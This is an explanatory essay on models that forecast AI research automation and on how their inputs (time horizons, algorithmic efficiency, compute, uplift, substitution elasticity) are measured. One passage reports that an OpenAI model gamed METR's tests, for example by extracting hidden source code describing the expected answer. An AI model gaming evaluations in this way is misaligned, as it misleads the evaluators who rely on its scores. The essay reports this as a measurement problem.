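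Nuclear winter would break Manabe and Wetherald's assumption that rising air ties the temperature of the ground to the temperature of the air above it. Thick soot would heat the upper air and shade the ground, and Jeevanjee and colleagues name nuclear winter as perhaps the most dramatic exception to the rule. A full climate model doesn't need the assumption because it calculates the temperature of each layer from the heat going in and out. Convection therefore weakens in the simulation when the air above becomes warmer than the air below. The model's rules for clouds and rain are less reliable in a nuclear winter, because modellers tuned them to an atmosphere with clear air and a sunlit surface.

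## Writing the equations for AI progress

AI research has no known laws like those of heat and motion, so people who simulate AI progress borrow equations from economists who study growth. Their simulations usually contain a loop in which AI systems do part of the research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems do a larger share of the research. The simplest version has three equations, short enough to work through by hand.

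### Compute, algorithms and the loop between them

*Compute* is the computing power that companies use to train, run and experiment with AI systems. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises when researchers find better methods. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company triples its compute, and its researchers find methods that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

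This definition treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more chips. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, explicitly assumes that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train an AI as capable as human professionals using the methods of 2020, and that later discoveries only reduce that amount. This assumption lets modellers describe the state of AI with a single number, but they then have no way to represent a discovery that lets AI do something no amount of compute would have allowed before.

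*AI R&D automation* is the share of AI development work that AI systems do themselves. It creates a feedback loop in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress, much as investment in factories let industrial growth drive further growth in World3.

### Kwa's three equations

Thomas Kwa works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In February 2026 Kwa published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, the product of about 15 hours' work. It simplifies AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has 33 parameters, to a model with eight. The first equation gives the research output R:

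R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, so the equation divides L by 1 − f. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so fast that they never delay the rest.

The division by 1 − f is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster:

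speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Suppose a project takes ten weeks and AI does five weeks' worth of the work almost instantly. People still need five weeks for the rest, so the project goes twice as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI could not speed it up further. Automating 90% of the work would make the project 10 times as fast, and automating 99% would make it 100 times as fast. Kwa guesses that f, the automated share of the work, was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which would mean an *uplift* (how many times faster people work with AI help than without it) of 1.33 to 2.

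The exponents α and ζ (zeta) represent diminishing returns. Twice as many researchers rarely produce twice as many results, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for computing time. With α at 0.2 and ζ at 0.7, which are near the middle of Kwa's ranges, a hundred times as much labour multiplies research output by only 2.5, while a hundred times as much compute multiplies it by 25. So automating 99% of the work, with everything else unchanged, would make research about two and a half times as productive. Most of the growth in research output in this model comes from compute, and Kwa supplies the path of compute as an input, as climate modellers do with emissions.

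The second equation says how research improves the algorithms. If S is algorithmic efficiency, then

growth rate of S = R / S^β

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.65, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate that the same research produces by 36%, so researchers have to raise their output by 57% to keep the old pace.

The third equation links capability to automation:

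f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

The left side is the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is how quickly further progress automates the rest. Plotting f against the number of digits in effective compute gives an S-shaped logistic curve. The share f rises slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and then ever more slowly towards 100%, which it never reaches.

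To run the model, a computer calculates R from the current labour, compute and automation, uses it to raise S a little, recalculates f, and repeats.

### From half to 99%

The third equation is enough for a rough forecast if effective compute grows at a steady rate. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Multiplying these rates gives 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, which this example holds fixed.

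Suppose f was 0.5 in January 2026. The ratio f/(1 − f) was then 1, and it has to reach 99 for AI to do 99% of the work. Effective compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v), which takes

T = (1/v) × ln 99 / ln 13 ≈ 1.79 × (1/v)

years. Kwa's guesses for 1/v run from 1.5 to 4.2:

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute from 50% to 99% | Years if f starts at 0.5 | Years if f starts at 0.25 |
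|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2.85 | 490,000-fold | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 4.2 | 240 million-fold | 7.5 | 9.3 |

The earliest date in the table is autumn 2028 and the latest is spring 2035. All of this spread comes from the starting share and v, and v matters much more. The required growth in effective compute differs by a factor of more than 200,000 between the top and bottom rows, but the dates are only a few years apart because effective compute grows 13-fold each year. If growth in compute or progress in algorithms slowed, the gap would widen.

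In the full model the growth rate changes from year to year. Kwa assumes that compute growth slows after 2029. He also assumes that the number of researchers doubles every year until then and grows by 10% a year afterwards. With parameters drawn at random from the guessed ranges, the median run reaches 99% in 2032. High values of β and 1/v delay that date the most, and the other parameters have modest effects.

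### When growth feeds on itself

In Kwa's model, people always do some of the research. If AI replaced them entirely, the workforce would consist of copies of AI systems. The number of copies that a company can run is proportional to C × S, because better algorithms let more copies run on the same chips. Putting C × S in place of the human labour term L/(1 − f) gives

growth rate of S = (C × S)^α × C^ζ / S^β = C^(α+ζ) × S^(α−β)

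If the company buys no more chips, C stays the same and the growth rate varies as S^(α−β). Better algorithms enlarge the AI workforce, which speeds up research by S^α, but they also leave harder problems, which slow it down by S^β. Growth therefore accelerates only if α is greater than β. If the first doubling of S takes six months, the next nine go as follows:

| α − β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
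|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |
| 0 | The same | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 10 years |
| −0.45 | 37% longer | 30 years |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 3.9 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then, and some modellers add a ceiling. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy by the research institute Epoch AI, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls in proportion to the number of powers of ten left before a maximum, which users choose.

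The bottom row uses an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.65, which are near the middle of Kwa's ranges. Those ranges run from about 0.1 to 0.35 for α and from 0.3 to 1 for β, so α is greater than β in only a small part of them. Progress could still be very fast without a runaway, because companies do buy more chips. If AI did all the research and compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the bottom row's values would lead algorithmic efficiency to settle at nearly sevenfold growth a year. Kwa assumes fivefold growth for the start of 2026.

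The condition is stricter in Kwa's own model, where people still do the last tasks. When f is close to 1, the speed-up 1/(1 − f) grows as S^v, so the exponent becomes vα − β. This exponent is always negative in Kwa's ranges, where vα is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so growth can't run away unless labour or compute itself starts to accelerate. Kwa made these assumptions to be conservative. The lack of a runaway in the simulated runs is no evidence against one, because the equations and ranges exclude it from the start.

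*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, examines what happens once AI can replace every human AI researcher. They expect a significant extra acceleration, though less than the most extreme predictions, and warn that their results depend heavily on guesswork and subjective judgement.

### How much the remaining human work holds back

Amdahl's law assumes that no task can make up for another. If people are slow to choose the next experiment, then faster programming doesn't help at all once the programs are ready. In practice it might help a little, because a team with plentiful code could try several experiments instead of choosing carefully. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is 0 if one input can't replace another at all and rises as replacement gets easier. Davidson gives a formula for the greatest speed-up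 possible with unlimited AI labour. In terms of σ it becomes

greatest speed-up = (1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ))

for any σ below 1. The three models assume different values for the tasks within research:

| Share automated | σ = 0 (Kwa) | σ = 1/3 (AI Futures Model, for coding) | σ = 2/3 (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

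These are upper limits, and a company with limited chips would not reach the highest ones. The columns are close together at 20% automation but differ by a factor of 10,000 at 99%, so a researcher who measured the speed-up in a company with little automation would have trouble telling which column was right.

As σ approaches 1, the ceiling disappears. Economists call this case the Cobb–Douglas function, and Kwa uses it for the trade-off between labour and compute. Its flaw is that infinite compute would give infinite progress even with a fixed staff. The AI Futures Model therefore sets the elasticity between labour and compute slightly lower, at about 0.87. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 in the period that matters, so the function's behaviour at infinity makes little difference. That is a good defence of a forecast that stops at 99% automation,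 but it doesn't justify using the same function for later years.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson estimated the *takeoff speed*, the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations could automate the tasks profitably and within a year. The key parameter is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second kind of AI than the first. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible.

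Three quantities multiply together to close this gap:

effective compute in the largest training run = algorithmic efficiency × compute per dollar × dollars spent

Kwa takes the growth of compute as given, but Davidson's model calculates it. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three core production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute. As AI automates more tasks, the economy grows and can spend more on chips, while hardware researchers design better ones. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it could readily automate about 6% of tasks, and that investment then accelerates.

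With Davidson's best guesses for the parameters, crossing the gap takes about 12 years if people do all the research and about 5 years if AI helps. When Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different values, the median takeoff lasted about 3 years, and the middle 80% of runs ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out the delay between developing an AI and putting it to work, and the delay while people move from automated tasks to other ones. The model also represents sudden jumps in capability poorly, and it assumes a path of investment instead of deriving it from what companies stand to gain. Adjusting for such factors by judgement made Davidson's typical takeoff about 30% longer, but also added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year.

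### GATE and the choice of how much to invest

*GATE* fills the gap in Davidson's account of investment. The first of its three modules turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into the share of tasks that are automated, and the third turns automation into economic output. Part of the output then goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses the investment path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

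It also includes physical and industrial limits that Kwa's model lacks. Chips lose about 30% of their value a year, and expanding the stock of compute quickly is disproportionately expensive because factories and specialized equipment take years to build. The planner can also substitute running time for training, since an AI that thinks for longer can match one with more training, up to a point. In Epoch AI's example, allowing 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect as ten times as much training.

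The research equation has the same form as Kwa's, but with money as its input:

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ / S^φ

Here I is spending on software research, θ sets how effective that spending is, and λ and φ correspond to α and β in the other equations. Epoch AI used spending as the input so that it would not have to track human and AI researchers separately. But if AI made each dollar of research much more productive, this equation would not reflect it unless someone changed λ or θ by hand. The feedback loop in *GATE* runs mainly through the wider economy, where more automation increases output and more output increases investment.

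A single planner also poorly describes rival companies that race one another or keep their best systems secret. Epoch AI acknowledges this, and notes that the model can't produce prices, wages or interest rates, which researchers could have compared with real ones. The model also leaves out both technical progress unrelated to AI and the effect of AI on research in other fields, such as medicine or materials. Some steps of a computation have to happen one after another, so adding chips may not speed up the very largest training runs. A single measure of effective compute doesn't capture this limit.

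### The AI Futures Model's three stages

The AI Futures Project, a group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, focused on research inside an AI company. Its model has three stages. The first ends with an *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. To estimate when this will happen, the group extrapolates METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It then guesses how long the horizon must be for an AI to replace the coders.

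The second stage covers *research taste*, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Taste matters because faster coding eventually stops helping. Once programs are quick to write, researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and can speed up only by choosing experiments better. The stage ends with a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, whose taste matches the best human's and which makes human researchers obsolete.

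In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. One milestone is *superintelligence*, an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, in virtually all cognitive tasks. The step from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence takes months in some simulations. In others, the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after companies add more compute.

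Growth can also run away if AI's research taste, its judgement about experiments, improves quickly enough. In a simplified version, better algorithms improve AI's taste enough to multiply research output by S^τ. With no new chips and no help from faster coding, growth accelerates only if τ is greater than β, the same kind of condition as before. With one set of median parameters, AI Futures Project found that taste alone isn't enough, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the one before. But the doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations. So whether the model produces runaway growth depends on how quickly AI's taste improves, which is much harder to measure than how fast it writes code.

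Kwa built the simpler model partly out of distrust of the time horizon. In the AI Futures Model, changing the one parameter that sets whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kwa preferred to start from uplift, arguing that researchers can estimate it more directly.

The four models differ in what they calculate and what they take as given:

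| | Kwa | Davidson | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | Given | Calculated | Calculated | Given |
| Hardware research | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effects through the wider economy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Research taste as a separate skill | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training data as a separate input | No | No | No | No |

The bottom row, training data, is the most worrying because AI companies need examples and practice tasks as well as chips. Modellers who leave it out in effect assume that data never runs short, or that it improves in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project guesses that including it would make the predicted dates slightly later. The delay could be longer for tasks that AI can learn only from slow, expensive experiments in the physical world.

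### Equations chosen for convenience

The research equations in these models are based on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises the productivity of whole economies. Economists have since applied it to particular technologies. It is a sensible starting point because it allows for growing research effort and increasingly difficult problems. But it summarizes how human researchers behaved in the past. Unlike the conservation of energy, which holds at any concentration of CO₂, the values of α and β may not stay the same when most researchers are machines.

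Kwa models the automated share of work with a logistic curve because it is the simplest function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Kwa adds that, beyond the halfway point, it seems natural for each step in capability to automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. In *GATE*, the automated share instead rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute until it reaches 100%. Epoch AI chose this relationship because it makes the model easier to solve, and notes that any other curve would fit into the framework.

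The choice of curve matters most near the end, because in Kwa's model the speed-up of human work rises from 10 to 100 as the share goes from 90% to 99%. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year and 1/v is 2.85, the share takes 2.4 years to rise from 50% to 90% on Kwa's curve, and another 2.7 years to reach 99%. If it instead rose in a straight line from 50% to 90% over the same 2.4 years and kept going, it would reach 99% about half a year later. Measurements at 50% and 90% could not show which curve is right, because the two agree at both points.

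This is structural uncertainty, and drawing thousands of values for v doesn't reduce it. Nearly every equation in the AI models has this problem. Climate modellers have a similar problem with their rule for cloud cover, but most of their other equations come from tested physics.

### Why modellers build them anyway

Anyone deciding how to prepare for advanced AI has to assume something about how fast AI will progress, and the alternatives to a model, such as expert surveys, are weak. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had not thought carefully about them.

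Writing a model as equations lets others see and criticize its assumptions. AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its AI Futures Model come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, but a reader who disagrees with a guess can change it on the project's website and see the effect on the forecast. The equations also make it easier to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives. AI Futures Project moved its forecast to earlier dates within three months of publishing the model.

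Working through the equations can also correct intuitions. Davidson found that a wider gap between useful AI and fully capable AI makes the fully capable kind arrive sooner, not later as one might expect, provided the compute needed for full automation stays the same. Useful AI then arrives earlier and has longer to help with the research, so takeoff is slower but ends sooner. This result doesn't depend on knowing the exact size of the gap.

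However, modellers can draw conclusions that are too strong from these exercises. After trying several variations, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. But the variations all use effective compute, similar research equations and an assumed path for compute growth, so their agreement is weak evidence, like agreement among climate models that share code. Kwa's exception for progress hitting a wall also covers much of what is in dispute, including whether compute keeps growing after about 2030.

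The builders of the AI Futures Model don't simply adopt its output. Lifland pushed his median date back by about a year and a half, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less for the period after full automation than for the years before it. He expects arguments about how to model the later period to matter more, for now, than better parameter values. He uses the model because he trusts no other single method more.

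## Finding the numbers for AI progress

Anyone who runs one of these models has to supply numbers for how capable AI systems are, how quickly algorithms improve, how much compute companies use, how much AI speeds up their researchers, and how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Outsiders can count chips fairly well. They could also measure capability well until 2026, when the best AI systems became too capable for the main test to measure. Outsiders have only a few estimates of the other quantities, which disagree widely, and AI companies keep most of the useful data private.

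### From task times to a time horizon

The AI Futures Model starts from METR's time horizon, so any error in the horizon carries over into the forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates it. METR has a collection of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. An AI system then attempts each task six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

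p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. Setting p to 80% gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. These values are close to METR's figures for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. So a company that needs an AI to succeed 80% of the time can give it tasks only a tenth as long as a company that accepts a 50% success rate.

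The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster than people do. METR's professionals also start with no background knowledge of the project, as a new employee would. Someone who already knew the code would often need much less time.

### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. No task takes a person longer than 30 hours. The following month, METR (2026) reported that the best AI systems had nearly saturated even the larger collection, meaning they passed almost every task in it.

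In March, METR (2026) examined the effect of this shortage. It found that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out at the top of the scale, where many tasks are placed partly because someone overestimated their length. This makes the best AI systems look better than they are.

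METR also corrected a mistake in its own procedure that month. A term in the fitting program had made all the curves slightly too flat. For a strong system, a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the correction cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Several other reasonable changes to the analysis would lower the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 further:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
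|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 7.2 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out published tasks and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, giving the system extra successes counterintuitively shortens its horizon, because its few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and METR has too few long tasks to fix the other end. The third row depends almost entirely on five research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. METR's stated uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, includes most of these values, and its largest source is the choice of tasks.

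The choice of tasks also affects the trend. From 2023 onwards, the horizon doubled every 165 days with the old collection and every 131 days with the new one. A hundredfold increase would take 3.0 years at the first rate and 2.4 years at the second. The new trend is based on only 14 AI systems.

By June 2026 METR could no longer settle on a single number. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends on how METR treats such attempts:

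| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three values robust, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

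### Other measures of capability

Other tests also become less useful as AI improves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, states that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently an AI learns to handle unfamiliar environments. Scores this high leave little room to measure further progress.

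A score also depends on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter built for it, but 62.7% when evaluators used neutral software. Modellers would have to decide which score describes the AI that companies use in their research.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that new tests can replace saturated ones without breaking the series. However, a single number hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Forecasters sometimes use a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the overall index doubles the 80% time horizon. If that rule held for each subject, the six-point gap would correspond to a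 horizon more than twice as long in mathematics as in software.

Models of AI progress need data on the length of tasks that AI can do inside an AI company. OpenAI and Google published figures on this in late 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculates from these figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours.

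Part of this gap is expected, because an expert may work up to ten times faster than METR's professionals, which would cut a four-hour task to 24 minutes. Naam puts the full gap at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, but those figures compare the companies' data with an extrapolation of METR's chart to newer systems. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure upwards for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible. The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but the real tasks are so much shorter that modellers shouldn't use a benchmark horizon as if it described everyday research.

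### Algorithmic efficiency is what is left over

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They estimate how much AI has improved, subtract the improvement that extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Economists measure technical progress in the same way, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

Any error in estimating how much compute a company used also causes an error in estimating algorithmic progress. Suppose a new model matches last year's best, and outsiders estimate that it used a tenth of the compute. The algorithms then seem ten times as efficient. If the company really used three times as much compute as outsiders think, the gain was only 3.3-fold.

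*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems helping to build better AI systems, collects the main estimates of how quickly AI training is becoming more efficient. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, becomes three times as efficient each year. For the whole training process, a 2025 estimate is 3.5-fold a year, and Ho's own 2026 estimate is tenfold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress in pretraining, at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues also note that researchers can now match GPT-2's pretraining performance about 700 times as efficiently as in 2019, when the model was released, a gain of roughly 2.5-fold a year.

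These estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Companies now put much more effort into the later stages of training, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, so an estimate for pretraining alone leaves out progress made there. Some of the gain may also come from better data. Researchers have little reliable information on the compute used for models released since 2024.

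Over five years, threefold yearly growth makes algorithms 243 times as efficient, and tenfold growth makes them 100,000 times as efficient. Kwa assumed fivefold growth for the start of 2026. Under that assumption, in the simple version of his model with 1/v at 2.85 and everything else unchanged, AI takes 5.1 years to go from doing half of AI research to doing 99% of it. It takes 6.4 years with threefold growth and 4.0 years with tenfold growth.

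If algorithms improve faster for large models than for small ones, as Gundlach's result suggests, some of the progress comes from methods that help only with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available compute. A company with automated researchers but no new chips would then soon stop making progress, whereas under Kwa's and Davidson's equations it would continue. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models simply because their companies kept building larger models, and with a fixed supply of chips they might have found different ones. We can't tell from the past record which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout it.

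### What companies do with their chips

Total compute is easier to track. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the compute used to train notable models grew 4- to 5-fold a year from 2010. But companies no longer publish training figures for their newest closed models, so the estimates for training compute become unreliable after 2024.

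Outsiders know even less about how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Modelers need this split because experiments and automated researchers play different roles in the equations. Epoch AI estimated that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute companies use to run automated researchers.

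OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. It could have gone from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and a modeller would draw very different conclusions from the two cases.

Staff numbers have a similar problem. Headcount at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between about 2022 and 2025, but the totals include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

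### How much AI speeds up researchers

Kwa's model starts from uplift, which researchers can best measure with a randomised trial. In 2025 METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source programmers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on those tasks, although they believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

The trial tested early-2025 AI on large projects that the programmers knew well, so it is weak evidence about newer systems. METR has since had trouble recruiting people willing to work without AI, and finding a control group gets harder as AI improves. Those who refuse are probably the ones who benefit most, so a new trial with the remaining volunteers would tend to underestimate the uplift.

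Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. The programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping them. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers who answered a METR survey in early 2026 put their own uplift at between 1.4 and 2. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 with Claude Mythos Preview, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate.

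In Kwa's model, the ratio of automated to unautomated work equals the uplift minus one, so each answer implies a different starting point:

| Uplift now | Share of research automated | Years until 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 75% | 3.9 |

These dates assume the same 13-fold growth in effective compute and 1/v of 2.85 as before. Settling the question of uplift would narrow the forecast by about two years, but the guessed range for v affects the forecast more.

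The laboratories publish other signs of automation. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with those of Claude Mythos Preview, and found that the model's choice was better 64% of the time. These figures suggest that AI is doing a lot of the work, but neither measures how much faster the research goes. A programmer with an AI can easily produce more code than a project needs.

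### An outside check at Anthropic

Until late 2026, no outsider had examined such claims with access to a company's own records. Anthropic then let METR investigate for 11 weeks, using internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff. METR's best estimate, published in November, was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an account of the findings by the careers and research charity 80,000 Hours, adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

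METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

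Private data also affected the estimated size of the speed-up. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when the newest unreleased models are included. People who look only at public models can still argue that the rate of progress never changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos Preview.

The acceleration also has possible explanations other than METR's. METR ruled out extra compute as the cause and thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have kept it going. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR saw records that they did not, which is a good reason to give its conclusion more weight. But the evidence covers one company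 over one year, and part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

If AI gives a company the equivalent of a thousand extra researchers but no extra chips, its progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Kwa sets it at 1, and the AI Futures Model uses about 0.87. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate this elasticity from AI companies' behaviour.

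They reasoned that when chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy many more chips per employee. Their first equation is

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, an elasticity σ of 2.58 means that compute per employee rises sixfold. If σ is 0, it doesn't change at all.

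Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Because most of these companies are young, the data contained 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The first equation gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute.

In the second version, they counted experiments instead of raw compute. A researcher who wants to improve the largest models may need to run experiments of nearly the same size, and those get more expensive as the models grow, even though chips get cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

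If σ is above 1, AI systems doing research could set off runaway progress even with a fixed stock of chips, provided the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, they could do so only if each discovery made the next one easier. In that case, human researchers could have set it off on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio never changed, because the error would only alter the constant. But assuming a fixed ratio also means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run stayed the same for a decade. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make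 the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, although the two sources may define research and training differently.

The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. Their headcounts include non-research staff, and they had to piece together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They present both results cautiously and don't choose between them.

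METR's findings at Anthropic are newer evidence on the same question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks must be wrong. In Kwa's model, with his mid-range exponent of 0.2 for labour, a company would need 32 times as much labour to double its research output without more compute, which is far more than an uplift of 2 or even 4. So either extra labour is worth more than Kwa assumed, or something other than AI labour caused much of the acceleration. Davidson considers the second explanation, that new training methods may have made progress easier for a while, and thinks a shortage of compute could still slow research later.

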